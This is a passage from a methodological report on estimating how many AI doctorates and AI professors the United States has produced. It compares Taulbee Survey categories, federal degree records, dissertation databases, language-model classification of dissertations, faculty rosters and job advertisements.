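Natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language, had no heading of its own on any of the lists from 2006–07 to 2018. Many of its graduates were presumably counted under AI, but a dissertation on search engines fits just as well under information retrieval, and one on spoken dialogue could go under human–computer interaction. Data mining could fall under databases, and machine learning applied to genetics or medical records under biomedical informatics.

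Between 2012 and 2018, departments listed 2,764 graduates under five headings that might include AI work: databases and information retrieval, graphics, human–computer interaction, informatics, and information science. If one in ten worked on AI, a broad count that already includes robotics and vision would rise by about 14%. One in ten is only an illustration, and finding the real proportion would require reading the dissertations.

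Robotics causes the opposite problem, because some robotics graduates work on planning and perception, which most researchers would call AI, while others work on motors and mechanical control. Counting everyone under "Robotics/Vision" therefore includes some people who don't work on AI, but excluding the category misses many AI researchers.

### Doctorates without a named area

The proportion of graduates without a named area changed little, from 23.8% in 2006–07 to 20.1% in 2007–08 and about 21% in 2008–2011. These figures combine graduates whose specialty the department did not know with those whose specialty was not on the list. Graduates with an unknown specialty could have worked in any area, including AI, but departments would rarely have recorded a known AI graduate as "other", because AI had its own heading on the list.

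The employment tables offer some evidence about the mix. In 2006–07, departments had no employment information for 45% of the graduates in the "Other/Unknown" column, but only 10% of those in named areas. In 2007–08 the figures were 43% and 16%. Many graduates in the column probably had no named area because their departments knew little about them. If so, there is no reason to think that AI was less common among them than among other graduates. The rest are more likely to have worked in fields that the list left out.

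There are two simple ways to handle unclassified graduates. Counting only classified AI graduates assumes that none of the unclassified graduates worked on AI, so the result is too low. Scaling up assumes that AI was as common among unclassified graduates as among classified ones. The result is probably a little too high, because some of the "other" graduates did work on something else. The true number is likely to be between the two estimates.

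### Splicing the two periods

Splicing two series means joining them by scaling one to the other where they overlap or meet. The data for 2008–2011 and 2012–2018 do not overlap, so no graduate appears under both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning". The simplest splice therefore treats the headings as equivalent.

The narrowest count takes the AI heading alone and ignores unclassified graduates. For 2008–2011 this gives 715 / 4, or about 179 doctorates a year. A broader count adds the 249 graduates in robotics and vision and scales the result to all 7,178 doctorates:

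(715 + 249) / 5,535 × 7,178 / 4 ≈ 313 a year.

For 2012–2018 the narrow count is 1,476 / 7, or about 211 a year. The broad one is

(1,476 + 541) / 10,274 × 12,968 / 7 ≈ 364 a year.

There are also two counts in between, which make only one of these changes.

| Definition | 2008–2011, per year | 2012–2018, per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI heading, classified graduates only | 179 | 211 | 18% |
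| AI heading, scaled to all doctorates | 232 | 266 | 15% |
| AI plus robotics and vision, classified graduates only | 241 | 288 | 20% |
| AI plus robotics and vision, scaled to all doctorates | 313 | 364 | 16% |

The choice of definition has little effect on growth but a large effect on the total. All four versions grew by 15% to 20% between the two periods, or about 3% a year, since the periods' midpoints are five and a half years apart. Over the whole eleven years, the broad count has about 3,800 doctorates, almost three-quarters more than the narrow count, which has about 2,200. Forecasters can therefore use any of the four definitions if they need only the growth rate, but they have to justify their choice if they need the total amount of past effort.

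Growth is this stable only if the definition stays the same throughout. Using the narrow count for 2008–2011 and the broad one for 2012–2018 makes the number of AI doctorates appear to double, from 179 to 364. Using the broad count first and the narrow one second makes it appear to fall by a third.

Unclassified graduates also have to be treated the same way in both periods. If AI was half as common among them as among classified graduates, the broad estimates become 277 and 326 a year, a rise of 18%. If it was twice as common, they become 384 and 439, a rise of 14%. But if it was half as common in the first period and twice as common in the second, the estimates rise by 59%, and the reverse produces a fall of 15%. The moderate growth in the table therefore depends on this ratio changing little between the periods. Nobody has tested that assumption, but the nearly constant share of graduates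 without a named area gives it some support.

The totals in Bizot's article are inconsistent, which affects these calculations. Bizot reports that 3,328 of the 12,968 doctorates had an "other" or unknown specialty, which leaves 9,640, but the table used for the figures above contains 10,274. A second table, which divides graduates by residency and ethnicity, contains 9,595, including 1,355 in AI and 519 in robotics and vision. Using the second table lowers the narrow count from 211 to 194 a year, but lowers the scaled broad count only from 364 to 362. The scaled estimates are safer to use because the shares are almost the same in both tables.

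Extending the series back past 2007–08 is harder because the old heading matches neither the narrow definition nor the broad one. One approach is to assume that AI's true share did not change between 2006–07 and 2007–08. The old heading had 14.9% of classified doctorates in 2006–07, and the new AI heading had 12.8% the next year. Multiplying the old count of 201 by 12.8 / 14.9 gives about 173 doctorates on the narrow definition. Replacing 12.8% with 17.0%, the share that includes robotics and vision, gives about 230 on the broad one.

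Any error in these conversion factors affects the figures for every earlier year. Chance alone can move a count of about 200 by 7% from one year to the next, and Zweben warned that such fluctuations were common in the specialty figures. The arrival of the information schools also changed the mix of graduates in the same year. Averaging several years on each side of the change in definition would reduce the effect of chance, but a real rise in AI's share during those years would then look like part of that change.

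## Dissertation databases and government degree records

A researcher can use a dissertation database to apply one definition of AI to several decades of work, which is impossible with the Taulbee Survey's published totals. Government records contain no titles or abstracts, but they cover almost every American university, including departments outside computing and those that don't respond to the Taulbee Survey.

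### Who supplies the records

ProQuest Dissertations & Theses is a commercial database whose publisher has collected American dissertations for nearly a century. Universities supply them under licensing agreements. The database held almost six million master's and doctoral theses from around the world in 2024, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of where American-trained scientists go to work. Entries list the author, university, degree, title, abstract and subject, which authors choose themselves.

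The study compared ProQuest's yearly totals in science and engineering with those of the Survey of Earned Doctorates, the federal census of new research doctorates. The two matched closely from 1980 until the late 2000s, and ProQuest still had more than 90% of the federal total after they began to diverge. The gap arose because some universities stopped sending dissertations to ProQuest and put them in their own free repositories. This hardly affects a study of emigration, but it matters when the counts are used to measure research effort over time. If coverage falls from 100% to 90%, the later count is a tenth too low. The loss is also uneven, because when a university stops submitting dissertations, all its new AI graduates are missing from the count.

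The Mathematics Genealogy Project, based at North Dakota State University, relies on volunteers and on people who submit their own records. It covers computer science and statistics as well as mathematics, accepts graduates from any country, and links each to a supervisor. Entries usually have no abstract, and people appear only if somebody submits them, so the project is more useful for tracing the students of known early AI researchers than for counting AI doctorates by year.

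For the Survey of Earned Doctorates, coordinators at each university send a questionnaire to new graduates, who name their own field. In 2024, 91.5% of graduates completed it. NCSES fills in basic details for the others from sources such as graduation lists, so its totals include them. Sixteen of the 459 institutions declined to list all their graduates that year, and NCSES found the information for 15 of them from other sources, such as ProQuest. The survey and ProQuest are therefore not fully independent, but the overlap is too small to explain how closely they match.

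The federal degree census is the Completions Survey of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education. Every institution that takes part in federal student aid must complete it. Universities report the number of degrees they awarded under each code in a national list of academic programmes, the Classification of Instructional Programs (CIP). NCES started the list in 1980 and revised it in 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2010. The 2000 edition marks code 11.0102, "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", as new. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* wrongly dates the code to 2016.

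### Four counts of computer science in the 1980s

These sources give different counts even for computer science doctorates as a whole. *Computing the Future*, from the National Academies, compares four series for the 1980s. The table shows three of the nine years and the nine-year totals.

| Series | Coverage | 1981 | 1985 | 1989 | Total, 1981–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal degree census | Computer and information sciences | 252 | 248 | 538 | 2,948 |
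| Survey of Earned Doctorates | Computer science and computing theory, without information science or computer engineering | 248 | 264 | 531 | 3,036 |
| NSF | Computer science, with information science | 232 | 310 | 612 | 3,319 |
| Taulbee Survey | Computer science in the United States and Canada, without information science or computer engineering | 230 | 326 | 625 | 3,371 |

Between 1981 and 1989 the degree census roughly doubled, while the Taulbee total grew by a factor of 2.7. Nearly all of this difference arose before 1985. From 1981 to 1985 the degree census fell 2% and the Survey of Earned Doctorates rose 6%, but the NSF series rose 34% and Taulbee 42%. From 1985 to 1989 every series grew by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2. These figures are good evidence that the output of doctorates doubled in the late 1980s, but not that growth had already begun at the start of the decade.

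In 1985 the Taulbee figure was 31% above the degree census, but its total over the nine years was only 14% higher. An error of that size is acceptable for a forecaster who needs the total amount of past effort.

Definitions explain some of the gaps. From 1980 to 1982 the NSF figures were 11 to 16 doctorates lower than those from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, even though only the NSF series includes information science. This is probably because the Survey series adds "computing theory and practice", which many lists treat as a branch of mathematics. By 1989 the NSF figure was 81 higher, perhaps because information science had grown while fewer graduates described their subject as computing theory.

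Including computer engineering makes a bigger difference to the count. Another table in *Computing the Future*, also based on the Survey of Earned Doctorates, gives 648 doctorates in computer science and engineering for 1989, compared with 531 in computer science alone. The extra 117, an increase of 22%, presumably went to computer engineers.

The Taulbee total went from 13 below the Survey of Earned Doctorates total in 1984 to 62 above it in 1985. A likely cause is the change in the source of the Taulbee figures that year. The Taulbee figures also include Canadian degrees, but these cannot explain the shift.

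According to Kent Curtis of the NSF, the agency's statistics had no separate category for computer scientists until shortly before he wrote, only an entry for computing theory under mathematics. Even afterwards, the agency classified departments with double names by the first part of the name, so the departments of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Berkeley counted only as electrical engineering. MIT was one of the main centres of AI research, so this rule probably hid a larger share of AI than of computing in general.

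But the rule applied to departments, and a graduate of MIT's department could still write "computer science" on the doctorate survey. Curtis's account therefore explains low figures in department-based statistics better than it explains the gaps between the four series.

The newest federal tables have a similar problem. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* lists 2,595 doctorates under computer and information sciences in 2024. A count taken from that heading alone omits another 549 in a separate group for interdisciplinary computer sciences, including 213 in "electrical engineering and computer science".

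### A check on recent Taulbee totals

Federal records also include many doctorates that the Taulbee Survey now misses. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), American universities awarded about 1,000 computing doctorates a year from 1997 to 2003, almost 2,200 in 2008 and more than 3,900 in 2023. These figures include computer engineering and some interdisciplinary fields.

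The Taulbee total for 2007–08 was about 85% of the federal figure for 2008, even though the survey also covers Canada. Its total for 2024–25 was about 56% of the federal figure for 2023. Over those periods, the federal count rose by more than three-quarters and the Taulbee count by 17%. Different definitions account for part of the gap, but the comparison strongly suggests that the Taulbee count missed most of the growth because participation in the survey fell.

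It also suggests that the estimate of about 4,560 doctorates, made by scaling the 2025 Taulbee total up to a full response, is too high. A narrower federal count, which adds computer engineering and the interdisciplinary group to the main heading in the 2024 tables, is lower still, at 3,396.

If a quarter of graduates work in AI, as in recent Taulbee data, the two federal totals imply roughly 850 to 980 AI doctorates a year in American computing. The earlier figure of 550 came from applying the same share to the incomplete Taulbee total. The actual number may be nearer the bottom of the federal range, because departments that don't answer the Taulbee survey may do less AI research than those that do.

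### AI as a federal category

A forecaster who looks up AI in the federal tables instead of using these estimates will find figures ranging from 33 doctorates a year to more than 15,000.

| Count | Year | Doctorates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree census, AI code | 2023 | 33 | AI Index |
| Survey of Earned Doctorates, AI | 2024 | 295 | NCSES |
| The same, plus data mining and machine learning | 2024 | 515 | NCSES |
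| Taulbee Survey, AI graduates entering academia, industry or government | 2024 | 442 | Stanford HAI |
| Degree census, software-related majors | 2024 | About 6,000 | Stanford HAI |
| Degree census, software- and hardware-related majors | 2024 | About 15,600 | Stanford HAI |

The smallest count includes 28 graduates from Carnegie Mellon, four from Capitol Technology University and one from Pittsburgh. MIT, Stanford and Berkeley are missing because the code classifies degree programmes rather than dissertations. Universities that train AI researchers within a computer science doctorate report them under a general computing code. The count would grow if more universities created separate AI doctorates, even without any increase in research.

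To get around this, Stanford HAI's 2026 report adopted a list of relevant majors from the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). Its software majors include computer programming and applied mathematics, and its hardware majors include electrical engineering, industrial engineering and materials physics. A broad list suits the White House report, which considered how to increase the supply of AI workers, partly by getting people to switch from other sectors. The list is far too broad for measuring research effort, since most people with a doctorate in materials physics have never worked on AI.

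The Survey of Earned Doctorates gives more believable numbers because graduates choose from a long list of fields. That list grew from 334 codes in 2020 to more than 1,650 in 2021, the year the current tables begin. Those tables show 167 AI doctorates in 2021, 205 in 2022, 211 in 2023 and 295 in 2024.

It is hard to tell how much of that growth is real. NCSES did not count "data mining and machine learning" separately in 2021, and the field had 259 graduates in its first year, 2022. That year, doctorates in plain "computer science" fell from 1,545 to 1,485, although American doctorates overall rose 10%. Some machine learning graduates had probably been listing their field as computer science. From 2022 to 2024, AI doctorates grew 44% but machine learning doctorates fell 15%, so the two together grew only 11%. Stanford HAI's figure for the same two years, from Taulbee data, is 22%.

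Even the combined count is probably too low, because a graduate who studied machine learning in a computer science department can truthfully choose "computer science" as their field instead. In 2024 a further 1,772 graduates chose it, and many of them must have written dissertations on AI.

### Subject codes, keywords and classifiers

Dissertation databases let a researcher classify a doctorate by its dissertation rather than by the name of the degree. The quickest way is to search by subject, but ProQuest recorded one subject per dissertation in the early years and later allowed several. A search across all subjects will therefore find more AI dissertations after the change, even if the research is the same. Shvadron and colleagues use only the first subject when they assign graduates to broad fields. This applies the same rule to every year, but in a search for AI it would miss anyone who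 listed computer science first and AI second.

The results of a keyword search depend on the terms used. A search for "neural network" also finds research on nerve cells, and one for "machine learning" misses many 1980s dissertations on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. Adding terms finds more AI dissertations but also more unrelated ones.

Two measures describe these errors. Precision is the share of the dissertations found that really are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI dissertations that the search finds. If a search finds *N* dissertations with precision *P* and recall *R*, the true number is

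*N* × *P* / *R*.

Suppose a search finds 500 dissertations, with 80% precision and 50% recall. The true number is 500 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 800. If authors later settle on the standard terms and recall rises to 80%, the same search finds 800 dissertations. The count grows 60% even though the field has stayed the same size. A long series therefore needs separate estimates of precision and recall for each period.

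A trained text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as AI or not AI. It can use the whole abstract, so it handles unusual wording better. But it reproduces the labellers' idea of what counts as AI, and it may do badly on decades with few training examples.

A classifier's precision falls when the category it looks for is rarer in the full data than in the test sample. Shvadron and colleagues trained a model to match graduates with their later publications. In a test sample in which half the candidate matches were correct, its precision was 96.6%. In the full set, where only 13% were correct, precision dropped to 83.2%, and they had to add a second model to remove the false matches. AI dissertations are also a small minority of science and engineering dissertations, so a classifier tested on a balanced sample would likewise be less precise when used to find them in the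 full set.

### A count by language model

The largest recent attempt to classify American dissertations is *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (2025), a working paper by Dror Shvadron, Hansen Zhang, Lee Fleming and Daniel Gross. It examines who pays for doctoral training and how many graduates work in technologies that the White House considers critical, including AI. The paper draws on 1.2 million dissertations from 1950 to 2022, mainly from ProQuest and supplemented by universities' own repositories, according to *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas*, an article in Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site.

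The same four researchers explain their classifier in the emigration study, where they applied it to the 491,896 people in their data who graduated between 2000 and 2019. They used a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4o mini, without training it on labelled dissertations. The model first condensed each title and abstract into one sentence on the motivation, task and method. It then used that sentence, along with the title, subjects and keywords, to classify the dissertation as inside or outside each of 18 technology areas, so a dissertation could belong to several. The researchers instructed the model to put precision ahead of recall.

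Because some areas were so broad, the team also had the model compare each dissertation with a list of narrower topics, such as generative AI or AI safety. The researchers had first removed topics they considered vague or repetitive. Even after this filter, 42.1% of all graduates fell under at least one critical technology.

AI was the second-largest area over the two decades, behind biotechnology (roughly 90,000 graduates). It ranked sixth as recently as 2015, but growth sped up sharply around 2017. In the funding study, the University of Maryland had 578 AI doctorates from 2000 to 2022, or about 25 a year, the fourth-highest total in the country. The team has published datasets of graduate counts by technology area, which forecasters can use directly.

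The category is broader than an AI specialty in the Taulbee Survey. The model classified dissertations by whether they were related to AI, so the count could include a biologist who used a neural network to sort cell images, along with someone who designed a new kind of network. Part of the rise after 2017 may therefore come from scientists adopting machine learning as a tool. The White House list also dates from 2024, so it may fit recent dissertations better than those from 2000.

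The researchers acknowledge that they had no correctly labelled dissertations to test against. They read some of the results informally and systematically checked only one field, quantum science. Nearly all of the 20 universities with the most quantum dissertations have a quantum research centre. Across universities, the numbers of quantum dissertations and quantum publications had a correlation of 0.9.

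The 0.9 correlation is decent evidence that the method ranks universities sensibly, but weak evidence that its totals are accurate. If the model had labelled twice as many dissertations at every university, the correlation would be the same. Large universities also tend to produce more of everything, which raises the correlation.

Maryland's quantum figures show how much the totals can vary between studies. The university ranks fifth in both, but it has 150 quantum doctorates for 2000–2019 in one and 258 for 2000–2022 in the other. To account for the difference, the three extra years would have needed an average of 36 graduates each, up from 7.5 a year before. The added repository data or a change in the classification probably explains most of the gap. The AI totals could be equally sensitive to such changes, and the quantum check does not test for this.

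Experts could estimate the model's precision by reading 300 randomly chosen dissertations that it labelled as AI. If they agreed with 80% of the labels, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. Measuring recall would take more work, because the dissertations the model missed are scattered among hundreds of thousands of others. Sampling mostly from likely fields, such as computer science and electrical engineering, would reduce the effort.

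### AI doctorates before 1994

The AI figures from both studies start in 2000, although the collection goes back to 1950. Running the same classifier on older dissertations would take little effort, but the results would be less reliable because more of the dissertations are missing. Maryland Today reports that dissertations were available for 75% of the 1.2 million graduates, and for about 96% of those since 2000. Since roughly half of the graduates finished in 2000 or later, the share for earlier decades must be only slightly above 50%.

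False positives would also be a serious problem. ProQuest has about 300,000 science and engineering doctorates from 1980 to 1999, or about 15,000 a year. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of them as AI, it would add 150 false AI doctorates a year. Computer science produced only about 250 to 330 doctorates in 1985, and most of those were not in AI.

It would be better to start with the fields where AI researchers were likely to be. Computer science awarded around 3,000 doctorates between 1981 and 1989, few enough to check by hand. At two minutes each, reading the titles and abstracts would take about 100 hours. For electrical engineering, mathematics and psychology, researchers could run a broad keyword search first and read only the results.

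Until such a count is available, a forecaster can combine the four series with an assumed AI share. Taking 10% of the lowest nine-year total and 15% of the highest gives a range of about 300 to 500 AI doctorates in computer science from 1981 to 1989. Raising the share from 10% to 15% increases the estimate by 50%, while switching from the lowest total to the highest increases it by only 14%, so better classification would improve the estimate more than a better total would. The range excludes AI doctorates from other departments.

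### AI doctorates in other departments

The federal tables give the size of neighbouring fields but not the share of their graduates who work on AI, so the shares below are assumptions, chosen to show which fields could matter. The first row leaves out computer engineering, which the Taulbee Survey already covers.

| Field | US doctorates in 2024 | Assumed AI share | Implied AI doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
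| Electrical engineering | 1,770 | 10–20% | 177–354 |
| Statistics | 641 | 10–30% | 64–192 |
| Cognitive psychology and cognitive science | 217 | 5–15% | 11–33 |
| Linguistics | 297 | 5–15% | 15–45 |
| Total | 2,925 | | 267–624 |

Adding these fields would raise the earlier estimate of 850 to 980 for computing by between a quarter and three-quarters. Electrical engineering accounts for more than half of the increase at both ends of that range. Psychology and linguistics contribute little, so even a large error in their shares would hardly change the total.

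The ratio of AI doctorates in computing to those in other departments has probably changed over time. Computer science departments were new in the 1970s, and people who would now join one often studied in mathematics, engineering or psychology. Applying today's ratio to that decade would probably undercount them. A classifier that searches dissertations from every department avoids this problem, provided its definition of AI excludes people who only use AI tools.

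### Europe and China

Figures for other countries cover an even broader field. The AI Index takes them from the OECD, which counts doctorates in information and communication technologies, a category that includes computer science, networks and microelectronics. In 2022 the United States awarded 2,759 of these doctorates, the United Kingdom 1,156, Germany 1,008 and France 733. The three European countries, together with Spain, Italy, Switzerland, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands, awarded 3,862, or 40% more than the United States.

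If between 10% and 25% of the European graduates worked on AI, those nine countries produced about 390 to 970 AI doctorates that year. The lower share is Muehlhauser and Sinick's estimate for AI within computer science, and the higher comes from recent Taulbee data. With either share, a series limited to North America may leave out about as many AI doctorates as it includes. The United States and Canada awarded only 36% of the doctorates in the fifteen countries the AI Index lists.

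The OECD data omit China and India, so the fifteen-country total of 8,490 is well short of a world total. A North American series can track world growth only if North America's share of all AI doctorates has stayed constant. China's rapid growth in research makes that unlikely, so the series probably understates recent world growth.

American records include many people from China. In 2022, 5,130 Chinese students were taking computer science doctorates in the United States, 39% of the international students in these programs. Among AI graduates who kept publishing, Shvadron and colleagues found that 20% to 30% had left the United States within 15 years. A forecaster can safely add doctorates awarded in China to those awarded in the United States, because each doctorate has one awarding country. Adding the number of researchers who work in China to the number of American doctorates would count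 returning graduates twice.

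## Counting AI professors

Professors are harder to sort by field than new doctorates. A department classifies each doctorate once, in the year of graduation, and can use the finished dissertation to do so. A professor may stay in post for forty years and change subject several times. Someone hired in 1995 to work on databases may now publish mostly on machine learning, so anyone counting AI professors must choose between field at hiring and current field. Many professors also work in several areas at once.

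The Taulbee Survey offers little help in counting AI professors. In its 2025 questionnaire, *Taulbee Main Survey 2025*, CRA asks about professors' rank, gender, ethnicity and residency, and about where new hires came from, but not about specialty. CRA's directory of its 2025 tables lists specialties only for doctorates. CRA's faculty tables for 2007–08 divide staff by position, type of department, gender and ethnicity, and Zweben's discussion of faculty in 2004 uses the same categories. Other editions may have included specialties, but the series would still have gaps in these years. A forecaster must therefore multiply total faculty by an assumed AI share or sort a list of professors by specialty.

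### Faculty totals since 1989

The totals need care when compared across years, because "faculty" has meant different groups at different times. The latest figures come from CRA's *Faculty Demographics*. In the table, "professors" are assistant, associate and full professors.

| Academic year | Professors | All faculty | Coverage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 | 2,550 | Not given | All 129 computer science departments | *The 1988–89 Taulbee survey report* |
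| 2004–05 | Not given | 5,919 | 189 of 229 computer science and computer engineering departments | Zweben |
| 2007–08 | 4,390 | 5,907 | Computer science and computer engineering | CRA |
| 2025–26 | 4,791 | 7,478 | At most 141 of 226 units, including information | CRA |

The 1989–90 total consists of 938 assistant, 718 associate and 894 full professors. The 2004 total also includes teaching staff, researchers and 295 postdocs. Comparing these totals makes the faculty appear to grow 5.8% a year for fifteen years. Counting only professors gives growth of 3.1% a year from 1989–90 to 2007–08. The 2007–08 count includes computer engineering departments, which the 1989–90 count leaves out, but they had only 210 of the 5,907 faculty in 2007–08.

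Figures for professors are also more reliable than those for other staff. One of CRA's tables for 2007–08 lists 353 teaching faculty and another lists 729. The tables' overall totals differ by only two people, but the second has fewer researchers and no "other" category, so departments probably put the same people under different headings. The numbers of professors, 4,390 and 4,428, differ by less than 1%.

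After 2008, the main problem is missing departments. The number of professors in the table rose only 9% between 2007–08 and 2025, but in CRA's matched cohort of 89 units it rose 12% in five years, from 2,955 in 2020 to 3,318 in 2025. Falling participation has probably hidden much of the growth, as it did for doctorates. Totals can also differ between tables in the same edition. The 2025 table of hiring plans has 5,556 current faculty instead of 7,478 because fewer units filled in that part of the survey.

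### Multiplying by the share of doctorates

The quickest way to estimate the number of AI professors is to multiply the number of professors by AI's share of new doctorates. For 1989–90, this gives about 255 AI professors if the share is 10% and about 380 if it is 15%. For 2007–08, it gives about 650, using the share from a year earlier, when departments listed 14.9% of classified doctorates under AI and robotics. For 2025, a share of 25% gives about 1,200.

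These results imply that the number of AI professors rose by more than 80% after 2007–08, while the number of all professors in the survey rose by less than 10%. Nearly all of the apparent growth comes from the rise in AI's share of doctorates. But that share describes one year's graduates, and most professors earned their degrees long before. When AI's share of doctorates rises quickly, its share of professors lags because departments replace only a small part of their staff each year.

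The method also assumes that AI graduates become professors as often as other graduates do. Strong demand from universities would make the estimate too low, and better offers from companies would make it too high.

### Rosters built from publications

A list of professors and their papers gives a more direct measure. CSRankings, a website created by the computer scientist Emery Berger, matches current professors with papers at selective conferences and groups the conferences by area. A researcher can use such data to count the professors who publish on AI, but the count depends on how much AI work makes someone an AI professor.

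A professor with two papers at machine learning conferences and six at database conferences counts as one AI professor if one AI paper is enough, as zero if most papers must be on AI, and as a quarter if each person is split between fields in proportion to their papers. The first rule gives the largest total, and that total grows fastest when people in other fields start using machine learning. The third rule is better suited to measuring effort, since a researcher-year can also be split between fields, but it gives too much weight to areas in which people write many short papers.

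A list of today's leading conferences will also miss more early AI research than later research, because early researchers often published in journals, books and technical reports.

Kalhor et al. (2023), in *Diversity dilemmas*, sorted doctoral advisors at top North American computer science programmes into subfields. The largest was "computing methodologies", ahead of theory of computation and computer systems organisation. They attribute its size to the growing importance of AI, which falls under that heading. But the heading also covers graphics and simulation, so its total is not a count of AI professors. A broad heading may be good enough for the study's purpose, which was to look for gender and nationality bias in admissions.

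### Rosters built from department pages

Department websites list professors whether or not they publish. Jeff Huang and his students at Brown University used these websites to build a dataset of computer science professors at leading American departments, with their subfields, degrees and the years they joined. Researchers can use it to count AI professors by name, but they cannot assume that leading departments represent the rest of the country. In 1989–90 the top 24 departments had 689 of the 2,550 professors, or 27%. If AI was more common in those departments than elsewhere, applying their AI share to all professors would give too high a total.

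*A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024) covered far more institutions. Over two years, Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, collected information on more than 16,000 faculty at nearly 550 American institutions. Software could retrieve about 80% of the pages automatically. Another 15% needed a browser, and the last 5% needed manual work before the software could extract the data correctly. The program extracted each person's name, title, rank and email address, and Wills sorted people into tracks by whether they both taught and did research, mainly taught, or mainly did research.

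This method doesn't depend on departments answering a survey. Repeating it on the same institutions also shows who arrived, left, was promoted or moved to another university. Its weaknesses are outdated pages and errors in extracting names from hundreds of different layouts. In departments that combine computer science with electrical engineering or mathematics, Wills counted everyone on the page. CRA tells such departments to leave out staff who work only in electrical engineering, so the two totals cover different people.

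Wills recorded no research areas, so the roster has no count of AI researchers. A researcher could produce one by looking up the papers or dissertation of each person on the roster and applying the same definition of AI to all of them. A random sample of 1,000 people would be enough to estimate AI's share to within about three percentage points.

### Hiring networks

Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016) also collected rosters, to study how universities hire. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* covers 2,659 tenure-track professors in 205 doctorate-granting departments in North America. In a hiring network, each professor links the university that trained them to the one that hired them. They found that hiring depended most directly on the relative prestige of the two universities and on the candidate's publications.

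The study's count of 2,659 professors is much too low to use as a total, about 40% below CRA's figure of 4,390 for that period. It averages 13 professors per department, while American computer science departments in the 2007–08 Taulbee tables averaged 23. The study needed both hiring and publication records for each person, which probably explains why many professors are missing.

The links to doctoral universities are more useful because they help match professors with their dissertations. Researchers could then use a classifier's labels for the dissertations to count the professors who trained in AI. This count would be based on professors' original fields, so it would miss anyone who switched to AI later. The same research group at the University of Colorado has also studied prestige and gender in computing subfields, which requires sorting professors by area, as an AI count would.

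Universities can also classify their own professors. For the 2021 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI asked a small group of universities how many of their tenure-track faculty focused on AI. Departments know what their staff work on, but each may define AI differently, and universities that are proud of their AI programmes may be more willing to answer. Adding a question about specialties to the Taulbee Survey would make a separate survey unnecessary, although its falling response rate would still be a problem.

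### Professors missing from today's rosters

A current roster with joining dates undercounts the professors of earlier years because it lists only people who are still in post. Counts for past years based on the joining dates omit those who have since died, retired or left for companies, even for the years when they were working. This error is called survivorship bias.

Its size depends on how many people leave each year. In the 2007–08 tables, CRA recorded 259 faculty losses: 103 people went to other universities, 60 retired, 42 took nonacademic jobs and seven died, while the others went part-time or left for other or unknown reasons. That is nearly 5% of all faculty except postdocs. If 5% leave each year, the share of a department's staff still there after *t* years is

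0.95^*t*.

After twenty years, about 36% of the original professors remain. Suppose a group of departments had 100 AI professors throughout that period and replaced everyone who left. A count based on today's roster would include only 36 professors at the start and 100 at the end, so the number would appear to have nearly tripled when it had stayed the same.

Moves between universities distort the count only if the roster gives the year each person joined their present department. Someone who became a professor in 1990 and moved in 2015 would be missing from the count for 25 years. Using the date of the first academic post fixes this, and the count then loses each year only those who leave the profession. In 2004, Zweben found that 75 people, or less than 2% of all faculty, had left academia.

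A constant departure rate works poorly over longer periods because retirement depends on age. Hardly any of the 894 full professors of 1989–90 can still be in post, and most of that year's assistant professors have reached retirement age. A rate of 2% a year would imply that about half of that year's professors were still working 35 years later. Because no correction factor can recover a group that has almost disappeared from the data, a researcher studying the 1970s and 1980s needs lists from the time, such as university catalogues.

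Current field labels cause an error in the opposite direction. If a roster now lists someone as a machine learning professor, the reconstruction counts them under AI from the day they joined, even if they spent their first twenty years on databases. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show which fields departments wanted at the time, so later departures don't affect them. Wills has collected them every year since the 2015 hiring season. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers posts starting in 2024. The data come from four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2023, and cover 423 institutions, 396 of them American. Wills counted only tenured and tenure-track posts in departments that included computer science.

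He divided each position equally among the topics listed in its advertisement, so a post open to security, robotics, machine learning or human–computer interaction counted as a quarter of a position in each. He then grouped similar topics into 16 areas. Artificial intelligence, data mining and machine learning together had 21% of the positions, up from 18% a year earlier and the highest share in ten years. Security had 18% and data science 10%.

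AI ranked second to security among individual topics, and came first only after Wills combined it with machine learning, natural language processing and related topics. He places vision and robotics in other areas, so his AI category is closer to the narrow Taulbee heading than to the broad one. AI, data science and databases together account for 34% of positions.

The number of positions is less certain than the shares. Wills estimates 879 in the body of the report but 865 in the abstract. A fifth of the institutions advertised "multiple positions" or similar without giving a number. Based on his earlier surveys of departments, he counted each of these as four positions at the top 100 American graduate schools and three elsewhere. These 83 institutions account for about 290 positions, a third of the total. If each had wanted only two people, the total would be about 125 lower.

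Advertisements for 27% of the 879 positions named no preferred topic. An AI share of 21% gives about 134 AI posts among the 640 positions with topics, or about 185 if the same share applies to all 879. However, departments that leave the field open may not hire AI researchers at the same rate.

In the 2025 Taulbee data, departments tried to fill 477 professorships and filled 360, or 75%. If AI searches for 2024 had succeeded at the same rate, 185 posts would have produced about 140 hires. AI searches may do worse, since posts of all kinds most often went unfilled because candidates turned down the offer. Many hires also do not add anyone to the profession. Of the new assistant professors for whom departments reported a previous post in 2025, 34% came from another university.

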